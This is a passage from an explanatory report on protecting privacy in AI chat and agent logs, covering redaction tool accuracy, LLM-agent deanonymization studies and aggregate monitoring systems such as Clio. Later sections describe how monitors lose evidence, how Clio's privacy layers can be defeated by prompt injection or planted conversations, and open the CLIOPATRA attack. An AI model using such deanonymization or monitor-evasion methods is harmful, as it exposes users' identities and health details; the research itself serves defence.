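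Accuracy also varies by language. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on simple synthetic sentences that state what kind of identifier follows. It found 96% of the identifiers in English but only 72% to 82% in eleven other languages, including Turkish, Bengali and Japanese. Uppala reports that the tool failed almost completely on Arabic and Cyrillic scripts, with F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.03. That result comes from one language per script, Persian and Ukrainian, and from names in encyclopaedic text, where the tool scored only 0.40 even in English. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, the tool found 86% of identifiers in Arabic and 89% in Russian. It may therefore not fail as widely on these scripts as Uppala found, but an operator with Ukrainian users should test it on Ukrainian text before relying on it.

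There is much less evidence on whether tools miss some groups' names more often than others'. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, but they give no rates by group. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation included a specific warning about "protected-group naming patterns", but the August 2026 version omits that phrase. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups of patients because they were removing the details that would define the groups.

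An operator could avoid that problem by putting names from different communities into the same few hundred sentences from its own logs and comparing how often the tool finds them. If the tool found "Emma Clarke" 99% of the time and "Tomasz Wierzba" 93%, Polish patients' names would leak seven times as often.

### How far the results apply to chats and agents

Doctors write in a small number of formats and hospitals know who their patients are, whereas a chatbot's users write in dozens of languages, misspell names and paste in other people's messages. There seems to be no published test of recall on a large sample of real conversations with AI systems, so an operator has to rely on indirect evidence.

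A lack of context is one likely problem. In OpenAI's synthetic English tests, Privacy Filter found 92% of telephone numbers when they were labelled in the text before them, 57% when the label came afterwards, and 32% when there was none. Letters usually have "Tel." before a number, but Osei's prompt has Ania's number in brackets after her name, with no such clue. In agent logs, the label may be a column heading hundreds of lines above the number. De Bourcy and colleagues found that recall fell as the distance between a number and the sentence explaining it grew.

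*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) comes closest to a test on chats. It describes a small detector, built at Cisco, for 12 kinds of identifier, mostly numbers. Hsu and Berlin used 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations to set it so that each category raised a false alarm in no more than 0.1% of conversations. A service with a million conversations a day could still get 1,000 false alarms a day in each category. They measured recall only on synthetic text, and the detector doesn't look for names.

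Hsu and Berlin also show that a detector's measured recall depends heavily on who labeled the identifiers. One public benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. They had a language model relabel the benchmark, counting only identifiers whose type was clear from the context. The same detector's recall for social security numbers was 92% by the new labels and 24% by the old ones. Two other models reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the new labels in about 70% of cases, so neither set is a perfect standard.

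Another benchmark counts only details about the writer, so it would lower the precision score of a tool that removed Ania's name from Osei's prompt.

Agent logs also contain passwords and access tokens, like those Khan and K S found in coding sessions. Privacy Filter did fairly well at finding such secrets in software code, with 96.5% recall and 75% precision, measured per token. It did worse on identifiers with an unusual layout, and recall fell to 63% when extra spaces broke them up, as might happen in text copied from a screenshot.

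Speed matters more for a chatbot than for a hospital. Burkin's language model took 0.4 seconds per nursing note on one desktop computer, so a million short messages would take almost five days. Hsu and Berlin's detector could process a million conversations in about five hours on a single, more powerful graphics card. An operator could run a small detector on everything and use the language model only on conversations that staff are about to read. Until the language model processed a conversation, the stored copy would still contain any identifiers the small detector had missed.

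### What over-redaction costs a safety monitor

A tool with low precision may still remove little text. In the nursing notes, Burkin's most thorough combination was wrong about nearly half of what it removed, yet it removed only 0.6% of the ordinary text. By contrast, Llama-3-8B found 99% of identifiers in the Oxford records with 8% precision. Since identifiers were under 4% of the words there, it must have removed roughly half of all the text.

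Which words a tool removes matters more for a safety monitor. A tool may delete technical evidence as well as diagnoses that look like surnames. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may mistake harmless strings for secrets, including hashes, the long codes that identify files. An investigator may need a hash to recognise known malware. Removing IP addresses and access tokens can hide that two suspicious sessions came from the same place or used the same stolen token.

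Names can also be evidence of a user's intent. A user who writes about following Sherlock Holmes home is probably writing a story, but a user who gives a neighbour's name and street may be planning an attack. After redaction, both users appear to want to follow "[PERSON]". A label such as "[FICTIONAL CHARACTER]" would preserve the difference, but the tool would have to judge correctly who is real.

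Some monitoring works almost as well after identifiers are removed. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method that uses a signal agents leave as they generate text to identify which agent in a group wrote each part. Replacing names, emails and telephone numbers with labels barely changed the method's accuracy in seven of nine arrangements of agents and reduced it slightly in the other two. But diagnosing a fault often depends on the identifiers themselves, which is why consistent codes worked so much better than ordinary redaction in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

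An operator can avoid part of the loss by running its safety classifiers on the original text and redacting only the copy it stores. However, any classifier it builds later can read only the redacted copy. Before choosing a redaction tool, the operator can run its current classifiers on a sample of conversations before and after redaction. If 100 conversations raise an alert before redaction and only 80 of them still do afterward, the operator can expect a later search of the stored log to miss roughly a fifth of such conversations.

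## Testing whether de-identified text can still be traced to a person

Even if software found every direct identifier in Dr Osei's log entry, someone might still recognise the family from the rest of the story. The software's recall would be perfect, but recall doesn't measure this risk. For that, the hospital needs a re-identification test, in which someone tries to name the people in the redacted text.

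### How details narrow to one person

Each detail in a story rules out part of the population. For example, a region of 8 million people might be half men, with ages spread evenly over 80 years and one person in 10,000 having the diagnosis, roughly the rate of Huntington's disease in Britain.

| Detail | Divide by | People who match |
|---|---|---|
| Region | – | 8,000,000 |
| Sex | 2 | 4,000,000 |
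| Year of age | 80 | 50,000 |
| Rare diagnosis | 10,000 | 5 |
| Month of admission | 12 | 0.4 |

The last step assumes that each of the five men entered hospital once that year. When the expected number of matches is below one, a man who fits every detail is probably the right one. On average, 0.4 other men fit, so there is about a 66% chance that nobody else does. Someone who could see every man's details and chose at random among those who fit would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 20% before learning the month.

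These divisions treat the details as independent, which they seldom are. Huntington's disease usually appears in middle age, so more than five people would probably match at age 58. But the table leaves out the falls, the daughter's decision and anything the letter says about the patient's job, all of which could lower the count. The table also doesn't show that a stranger could find the man, since strangers can't search a region by diagnosis.

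*TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool that replaces identifiers in clinical notes with realistic fakes, acknowledges that combinations of age, date and location can still distinguish a patient. The k-anonymity standard addresses this by requiring at least k people in a dataset to share each such combination. An operator with a patient register can count how many people share one. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a test of medical AI agents, a language model gathers details scattered across an agent's messages, such as vital signs and the number of earlier visits. Software then counts how many of 205,504 emergency patients match those details. A patient is considered re-identifiable if ten or fewer match, a threshold based on a US rule against publishing counts below 11. By that threshold, the five men in the table would be at risk even before anyone knew the month.

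The order of events can identify someone too. A divorce, an overdose and a move abroad are each common, but few people have had all three in that order. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists compared rewritten case histories with the originals. In one case, all five found an ordinary language model's version easier to recognise than the version by a tool designed to disguise the story. The ordinary model had removed the explicit identifiers but kept the course of the illness. In another case, both versions reminded psychiatrists of the original patient.

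### What a test assumes and what it counts

The evaluator first decides what outside information the tester can use, such as the open web, a hospital's list of patients, or a few facts that a neighbour would know. The tester then looks for candidates, ranks them by how well they fit the text, and either names the best one or abstains.

When the list of candidates is long, ranking them usually takes two stages. Software first converts each text and each candidate's profile into a series of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and shortlists the closest candidates. A language model then compares the shortlisted candidates in detail, picks one and gives a confidence rating. The evaluator can ignore answers below a chosen rating, which leaves fewer names but makes a larger share of them correct.

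Suppose the hospital gives a tester 1,000 redacted entries and a list of possible patients. The list includes the patients in 600 of the entries.

| Tester's answer | Patient on the list (600) | Patient not on the list (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Right person | 30 | – |
| Wrong person | 10 | 8 |
| No name | 560 | 392 |

Recall is 5% (30 of the 600 people on the list), and precision is 62.5% (30 of the 48 names given). The 18 wrong answers can also do harm, because each links a person to someone else's illness.

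Precision depends heavily on how many of the people in the text are on the list at all. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, express this as a formula. Let π be the share of texts whose subject is on the list. For those texts, let T be the rate of right names and F the rate of wrong ones. Let N be the rate at which the tester names somebody when the subject is not on the list. Then

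precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

In the invented test, π is 0.6, T is 5%, F is 1.7% and N is 2%. If only one entry in 100 concerned someone on the list, an equally skilled tester's precision would fall to 2.4%, so about 40 of every 41 names would be wrong.

### The motivated intruder

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends imagining a "motivated intruder" as a starting point. According to a summary by the law firm Boyes Turner, this intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and uses investigative techniques such as asking people who know the subject. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, an organisation should consider what is reasonably likely and can ignore purely hypothetical risks. It should also consider hackers and rogue employees. For example, a hospital clerk who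 went looking for Tomasz Wierzba would know far more than a stranger.

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which one team anonymised the report of a trial of eye drops for people with diabetes, and a separate team tried to name the trial's 500 American participants. The second team searched social media, death records, hospital data and other sources. After 145 hours, it had six suspected matches, four from death records and two from Facebook and Reddit, and had low confidence in all six.

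Branson and colleagues concluded that the anonymisation could protect patients adequately. Besides removing names, the first team had generalised or deleted dates, demographic details and medical history until the estimated chance of re-identification was at most 9%, the ceiling that European and Canadian medicines regulators recommend. The result is therefore weak evidence about a log in which software has removed only the listed identifiers. The researchers included staff of the firm that did the anonymising and of Novartis, whose group includes the trial's sponsor.

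Nobody could check the six matches, because the company never had the participants' names. Branson and colleagues collected results from earlier tests in which the matches could be checked.

| Data | Source of the suspected match | Suspected matches that proved right |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 hospital admissions, de-identified under Safe Harbor | Marketing list of 30,000 people | 2 of 20 |
| Washington State hospital records | 81 news reports of people in hospital | 8 of 35 |
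| UK Labour Force Survey | The web | 6 of 50 |
| UK Labour Force Survey | Commercial data | 14 of 50 |
| UK census tables | Intruder's knowledge of a neighbour | 36% |
| UK census tables | Intruder's knowledge of self or family | 61% |

A test that counts every suspected match as a success will therefore greatly exaggerate the risk. The last two rows also suggest that knowing someone personally is more help in identifying them than a purchased list, though the datasets differ too much for a firm comparison.

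### Tests on clinical notes

A re-identification test can also guide redaction. In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022), Morris, Chiu and colleagues trained a model to match documents with profiles of people. Their software masked the most revealing words in each document until the correct profile fell to a chosen rank among the model's matches. It removed many identifying details that a search for names and places would have missed, while masking fewer words overall than the methods it was compared with. But the documents were Wikipedia biographies, whose subjects are easier to look up than patients.

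Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, applied the matching idea to real patients with heart failure at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They trained one small model to encode redacted notes and another to encode patient profiles, so that each note's encoding was close to that of the right profile. The profiles had 14 fields, including address, date of birth and record number. Even when the best of three redaction tools had masked more than 20% of the text, the system matched 9% of notes to the right patient from a list of several thousand. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers, and one of these needed only the patient's age, sex and city.

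The 9% comes from notes chosen because they contained many of the profile fields, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary note. When Morris and colleagues initially used whichever note was listed first for each patient, the system identified only 5% of the patients. Choosing the fuller notes and letting the system read more of each one raised its accuracy in training to 90% before heavy masking. But the system was also weak at matching notes to patients. It sometimes chose the wrong patient with more than 95% confidence when the right record number was still visible in the note. A newer model might do better on the same notes.

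Jiang, Liu and colleagues at New York University (2026) criticize Safe Harbor in *Paradox of De-identification*. They argue that a patient's identity shapes the details Safe Harbor leaves in a note as well as those it removes. In their example, a note has no birth date or postcode but still says the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that she is an adult woman, probably from a wealthy area. Software could remove the mention of dressage, but a doctor needs to know about the pregnancy.

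Jiang and colleagues tested the argument on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients, after removing the identifiers with Philter. They trained a small language model to predict six facts from each redacted note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They chose these as rough substitutes for sex, birth date and postcode, which together can single out more than 87% of Americans. The simulated attacker then searched a complete register of patients for everyone who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

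The best version picked the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the best rate from always guessing the most common categories (0.0091%). The model correctly identified the patient's sex in more than 99.7% of notes. It predicted the borough almost as well from redacted notes as from the originals, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.83 respectively. Addresses that Philter missed may explain some of this accuracy. Predicting the borough from the diagnosis alone gave an AUC of 0.59, only slightly better than guessing.

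Jiang and colleagues calculate that even a rate of 0.34% would expose more than 800,000 people if it applied to the whole urban population of the United States. They assume, without defending it, that the rate stays the same however many people the attacker has to choose from. But their six facts have only 5,760 possible combinations. An attacker who picks at random among the people who share a combination will, on average, pick correctly at most once per combination, so the same attack with a single national register would name no more than about 5,760 people correctly. An attacker could name more by using separate hospital registers, or by using the rest of the story to choose among the people who share a combination.

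### Synthetic notes

Some hospitals hope to avoid the problem by sharing synthetic notes, which a language model writes to resemble real ones. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, compared the two kinds using membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a dataset. The attack reveals less than the name of a note's author would, but learning that someone's record is in a Huntington's dataset reveals that they have the disease. De-identification did not stop the attack on real notes. Synthetic notes that worked about as well as real ones in a clinical task raised similar privacy concerns.

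Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, compared the approaches by measuring how much someone who already knows a little about a person can learn. They took three facts at random from each original record and reworded them. Software then searched for the sanitised record that best matched those facts, and a language model judged how much of the original information that record revealed. In a set of patient descriptions, 74% of the information could still be inferred after Microsoft Azure's commercial tool removed the identifiers, compared with 48% for synthetic text from a model trained on the private records. A neighbour who knows Tomasz's age, his falls and his daughter could use such a search to learn his diagnosis.

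These percentages are shares of information, not of people named, and the patient descriptions come from medical examination questions, so there was nobody to name. The 74% also partly reflects the medical facts that a redaction tool is supposed to leave in place. The result is still a useful warning for logs, because it shows that removing names does little to stop a reader who knows the person from finding the right entry and reading the rest.

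### Interviews and online accounts

Xin and colleagues also used WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. But nobody seems to have measured how many people a tester could identify from a large chatbot log. The closest evidence comes from interviews about AI, in which people describe their work much as they would to a chatbot.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent with web search looked for the publications. The agent rated its matches for seven interviews as very high confidence. Li compared each with the transcript and accepted six. Some of the publications were theses, which have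 a single author and so identify the speaker. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

The six scientists make up 25% of the 24, but about 5% of all 125. They could still be harmed, since scientists in the interviews admitted to doubts about their own skills and criticised colleagues. Li notified Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Chatbot users have usually not agreed to such a release.

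Lermen and colleagues tested a different agent on 33 of the same scientists. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. They could not be certain, because Anthropic has not published the participants' identities.

Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed links, names and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and gave wrong names for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers acknowledge that these users were not trying to hide their identities. The rate for more cautious users is probably lower.

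People are much easier to trace when more of their text is available. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a reason not to use the same code for a person in a log year after year. Codes that change with each conversation or agent run would limit how much text anyone could link to one person, but they would also hide patterns that develop slowly from the safety team.

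Li returned to the problem in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which avoided uncertain identities by starting with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. A language model used public information about each person to write an invented interview, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. Volunteers could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. Wen and Li then tested 15 combinations of models and settings, blocking search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The best five combinations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models identified between 15% and 28% from what they had learned in training.

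Wen and Li next tested ordinary redaction on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had already identified the interviewee. After a tool masked the named people, places and organisations, 85% of these interviewees were still identified by at least one attacker. The 85% applies only to these 143 of the 822 interviews, because the researchers left out those in which no attacker had identified the interviewee. Redaction lowered the average success rate of a single attacker on the 143 from 75% to 62%.

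Replacing revealing details with false ones cut the average to 34%, though several attackers noticed contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. Wen and Li cut it to 35% by training a small model on past attacks to find revealing phrases, then deleting those phrases, which made up only 2.6% of the characters. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) instead mask revealing passages and have a model rewrite them. On real interviews, their method kept more of the useful context than an earlier rewriting tool at about the same level of privacy.

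### Whether the tests give attackers too much help

A tester who chooses from a closed list has a much easier task than a real attacker. In the heart-failure study, the right patient was always among several thousand candidates. In a city of millions, many more people would share the patient's age and sex. The agents that searched the web had no list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of a longer list by matching LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000, a modest loss for a list 89 times as long.

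It is harder to know how well attacks work when most of the people in the text can't be found at all. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could find 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision. By their formula, an attacker with that precision could name a wrong person for only about one in a million of the users without a match. They tested 5,000 such users, and even if the attack made no errors on them, the true error rate could be one in 2,000, which would put precision below 2%. The evidence that attacks work when matches are rare is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that they work on long lists of candidates.

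Some tests also assume knowledge that few attackers have. Jiang and colleagues assume the attacker has a complete patient register and many labelled notes to learn from, and Xin and colleagues take the attacker's three facts from the record itself. Whether these tests assume too much depends on who might read the log. A stranger would have none of this information, but a hospital employee may well have the register, and a relative may know far more than three facts.

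Li's agent needed only the web, but it succeeded because scientists publish their work. In Wen and Li's tests, the attackers' confident answers identified an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors, who share their credits with large casts. Patients don't usually publish their illnesses, so a stranger who stole the hospital's log would probably find it easier to identify Osei, whose speciality and research may be on the hospital's website, than Tomasz. Someone in Hollin Bridge would probably find Tomasz easier to identify.

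The last objection is that few people are known to have been harmed by such attacks. Branson and colleagues' intruders found six doubtful matches in 145 hours, and the Safe Harbor test in their table confirmed two people out of 15,000 records. Many apparent successes also fail when checked. Wen and Li's agents searched all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews and proposed a named person with high confidence for 72 of them, but the same name came up in at least three of four runs for only 42. A second method added one more, and the resulting 43 matches, 3.4% of the interviews, remain unconfirmed.

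There are real cases of re-identification. Wen and Li cite AOL's release of users' search logs in 2006, and Li cites research that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing the generated text. Linking logs this way doesn't require inferring anything about the person's life, because searching for a distinctive sentence may be enough. Victims may never learn how someone identified them, so a count of known cases would be too low. The older human tests are a poor guide to how long an attack takes today. An agent that takes four minutes per interview could try all 24 of Li's in about an hour and a half.

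### Making a result interpretable

The hospital has one advantage over most of these researchers, which is that it knows who the patients are and can check every answer. It could report its invented test like this:

| Item | Hospital's report |
|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 redacted entries, chosen at random from one month |
| Reader imitated | A clerk with a list of 20,000 patients and access to the web |
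| Patients on the list | 600 of 1,000 |
| Answers | 30 right, 18 wrong, 952 abstentions |
| Right answers using only sex and age | 1 |
| Right answers where redaction had missed an identifier | 9 |
| Effort | Six minutes and 80 cents per entry |
| Tester | Model version, settings and date |

A better redaction tool could prevent the nine matches that relied on missed identifiers. The other 21 came from the stories themselves, so finding names more reliably would not prevent them. For those, the hospital would have to delete or generalise more details, or let fewer people read the text.

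It should repeat the test for each kind of reader it worries about. An outside auditor without the patient list might be able to name only two people. Sending redacted text to the auditor may then be acceptable, even though letting every clerk search it is not. The report should also give separate results for patients with rare diseases. An average of 3% could mean that everyone runs a small risk, or that nearly all the patients with Huntington's disease are identifiable and hardly anyone else is.

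A re-identification rate should be reported with the number of people or conversations it applies to. If a tester could trace one entry in 10,000, a hospital sharing 1,000 entries would probably expose nobody, but the 20 million chats that OpenAI gave to the publishers' lawyers would include about 2,000 traceable ones.

The date of a test matters because models improve while the stored text stays the same. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. New information also appears on the web, and Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as they publish the projects they described. A hospital that deletes its log after 30 days can reasonably rely on a test with current models, but one that publishes redacted conversations can't take them back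 and has to expect stronger models to be used on them later.

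## Replacing conversations with aggregate summaries

All of those tests assume that somebody will read the redacted text. The hospital could instead use aggregation, in which software reads the entries and staff see only counts and summaries of groups of entries. A safety analyst might learn that 340 conversations last month concerned discharge letters and that doctors corrected the dose in 60 of them, but would not see Tomasz Wierzba's letter.

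The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the system's design and includes most of its instructions.

### From a conversation to a group description

Clio starts with a sample of raw conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted and which languages appear. Its instructions limit open-ended answers to two sentences and forbid telephone numbers, names, places and all other proper nouns. Dr Osei's exchange might become "The user asked for a discharge letter for a patient with a hereditary disease", because "Huntington's" is a proper noun.

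Another program converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into k groups. It places each answer with the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Anthropic keeps k secret because someone running many accounts could use it to work out how much traffic they can send without forming a visible group.

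Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic's 2026 description of the system mentions these minimums without giving figures. Outside researchers who rebuilt Clio used a minimum of 50 conversations.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes each remaining group. It receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from the group and the 50 nearest ones from outside, to show what distinguishes the group. It then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, again without private details.

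Finally, an auditor model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person or small group, and 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. A 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it reveals nothing identifying. Clio removes descriptions that score 1 or 2 and arranges the rest in a tree, so an analyst can move from "writing help" to narrower topics. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

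### Testing accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped them, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful topics, which matter more to a safety team, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about these topics and partly to overlap between them, such as between conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

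Because Clio received the list of topics before the last step, these figures measure how well it sorts conversations into known categories, not how often it would discover a new one. When Clio generated its own categories, Tamkin and colleagues judged them sensible but gave no score.

Human reviewers read 200 real conversations, half of which safety software had flagged, and found 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary tended to include the more harmful requests and omit others.

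For privacy, the auditor model scored the text at three stages of a run on 5,000 real conversations.

| Stage | Share scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Group descriptions | None (nearly all scored 5 and a few scored 4) |

The absence of private descriptions in the last row is limited evidence that the method protects privacy. If the groups averaged 100 conversations each, the figure Anthropic used to estimate costs, there were only about 50 descriptions, and finding no private ones among 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. The auditor may also have missed private information. It classified about 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly, but Tamkin and colleagues had made the private ones by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into safe descriptions. Unlike the testers in the re-identification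 studies, nobody tried to identify a real person from the results.

### What the safety team found

Anthropic's safety team uses a different version of Clio. It doesn't drop small groups or audit the descriptions, and it can link results to individual accounts. The changes make sense, since a minimum of 50 would hide a ring of eight accounts. But they remove two of Clio's four layers of privacy protection, leaving only the two instructions to omit private details. Anthropic relies instead on restricting the results to a small number of authorised staff, as it explains in Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

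Clio's clearest success was finding coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement published with the paper, reports that in late September 2024 the system exposed a network of automated accounts generating spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role-play. A third case involved people reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some attempts whose wording varied enough to evade software that looks for repeated text.

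Anthropic also used Clio to look for uses it hadn't anticipated. In October 2024, it released a model that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated one, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, Claude picked out conversations about politics and voting, and staff then examined groups of these conversations. Most of the political activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

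The third use was to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was in a random sample of 500,000. Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed (a correlation of 0.71), so the groups where they disagreed were worth examining.

| Kind of error | Examples |
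|---|---|
| Classifiers flagged harmless conversations | Job seekers' CVs; programming questions about security; combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons |
| Classifiers missed prohibited ones | Translations of sexually explicit text; requests for "unconstrained" role-play, of which they flagged 31% |

Safety classifiers probably flag CVs by mistake because CVs are full of personal details, which also appear in attempts to track people. An operator could fix that error without knowing whose CV it was. Aggregate summaries are most useful in cases like this, where the safety team needs to know only what kind of conversation its classifier gets wrong.

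But Clio can easily miss rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A failure that affects one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, too few to meet a minimum group size of 50. If the hospital's assistant had 5,000 conversations a month, a fault would have to affect at least 1% of them to meet that minimum, even if all the affected conversations were grouped together.

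### How Anthropic has used Clio since

Anthropic has since used Clio for research on subjects other than usage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how Claude may disempower its users, began with about 1.5 million interactions from one week of December 2025. Automated screening kept 110,233 of them, and classifiers processed the transcripts without anyone reading the raw text.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only group descriptions and tallies, which Anthropic also released to the public. Where these revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregate data to its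 safety staff.

The pilot showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and researchers who can't open the conversations may not notice. The teams therefore practised on the public WildChat conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Clio's descriptions of conversation groups tend to overstate harm. Clio's instructions slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will always report a problem. Anthropic therefore advises against using these groups to estimate how common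 a harm is. An operator could use them to find possible problems, then count those with a classifier that has fixed categories.

### How other companies have studied their users

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used predefined categories. HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* reports that software removed identifiers from about 1.1 million conversations before classifiers labelled the messages by topic, purpose and relation to work. The researchers saw only the labels. To compare usage with people's jobs, they sent approved queries to an outside company that held the data. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, those queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

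OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down usage by topic, country, age group and whether users have typically masculine or feminine names. Anyone can download the tables from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

Google's method is closer to Clio's. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemini models summarised 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April, after filters had removed personal details. Software then grouped the summaries and matched the groups to official lists of occupations and household activities. Microsoft also used filters and classifiers for its Bing Copilot chatbot, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports only broad measures, each covering more than 200 users.

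| Study | What read the conversations | Smallest group | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot, 2026 | Claude | A minimum number of accounts and conversations | Group descriptions and tallies |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT, 2025 | Classifiers with fixed labels | 100 users in the employment queries | Statistics |
| Google's ATLAS, 2026 | Gemini models | 10 users | Statistics; a small internal team holds the data |
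| Microsoft's *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026 | Filters and classifiers | More than 200 users | Statistics |

The companies set minimums of 10, 100 and 200 users, apparently by judgment and without a common standard. The type of output probably matters more than the minimum. A written description can repeat a diagnosis that someone typed, but a fixed label such as "health question" can't. However, a classifier with fixed labels would have missed the spam network unless someone had already created a label for it.

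### Why these protections give no guarantee

A minimum group size ensures that a description covers at least a set number of people, but the description can still reveal something about each of them. If a report stated that all 52 doctors on the night rota had asked about sleeping pills, anyone who knew that Dr Osei worked nights would learn that Osei had asked about them. Readers can also use subtraction to uncover a group that the operator has suppressed. In Anthropic's example, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as "low" frustration and 29% as "medium", so the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a fact about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

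Setting a minimum group size also assumes that the accounts belong to different people. If an attacker controls 49 of the 50 conversations in a group, the summary may mostly describe the remaining one.

A language model instructed to omit private details will usually do so, but nobody can prove how often it will fail on new text. The text may even contain a prompt injection, which is a passage written so that the model treats it as a command.

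Adding privacy layers helps less when they fail on the same text, as when redaction tools miss the same identifiers. Someone could also design a message to pass every layer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be correlated, and they found formal guarantees hard to apply to rich written descriptions. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* calls Clio's protections heuristic for this reason, and proposes summaries with a mathematical guarantee.

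### The CLIOPATRA attack

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) combine these weaknesses to attack a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They had Claude write 100 realistic medical chats as targets, and mixed each one with 1,000 real WildChat conversations. The attacker knows the target user's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases the user has. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and its minimum group size, can submit conversations, and can read the published descriptions.

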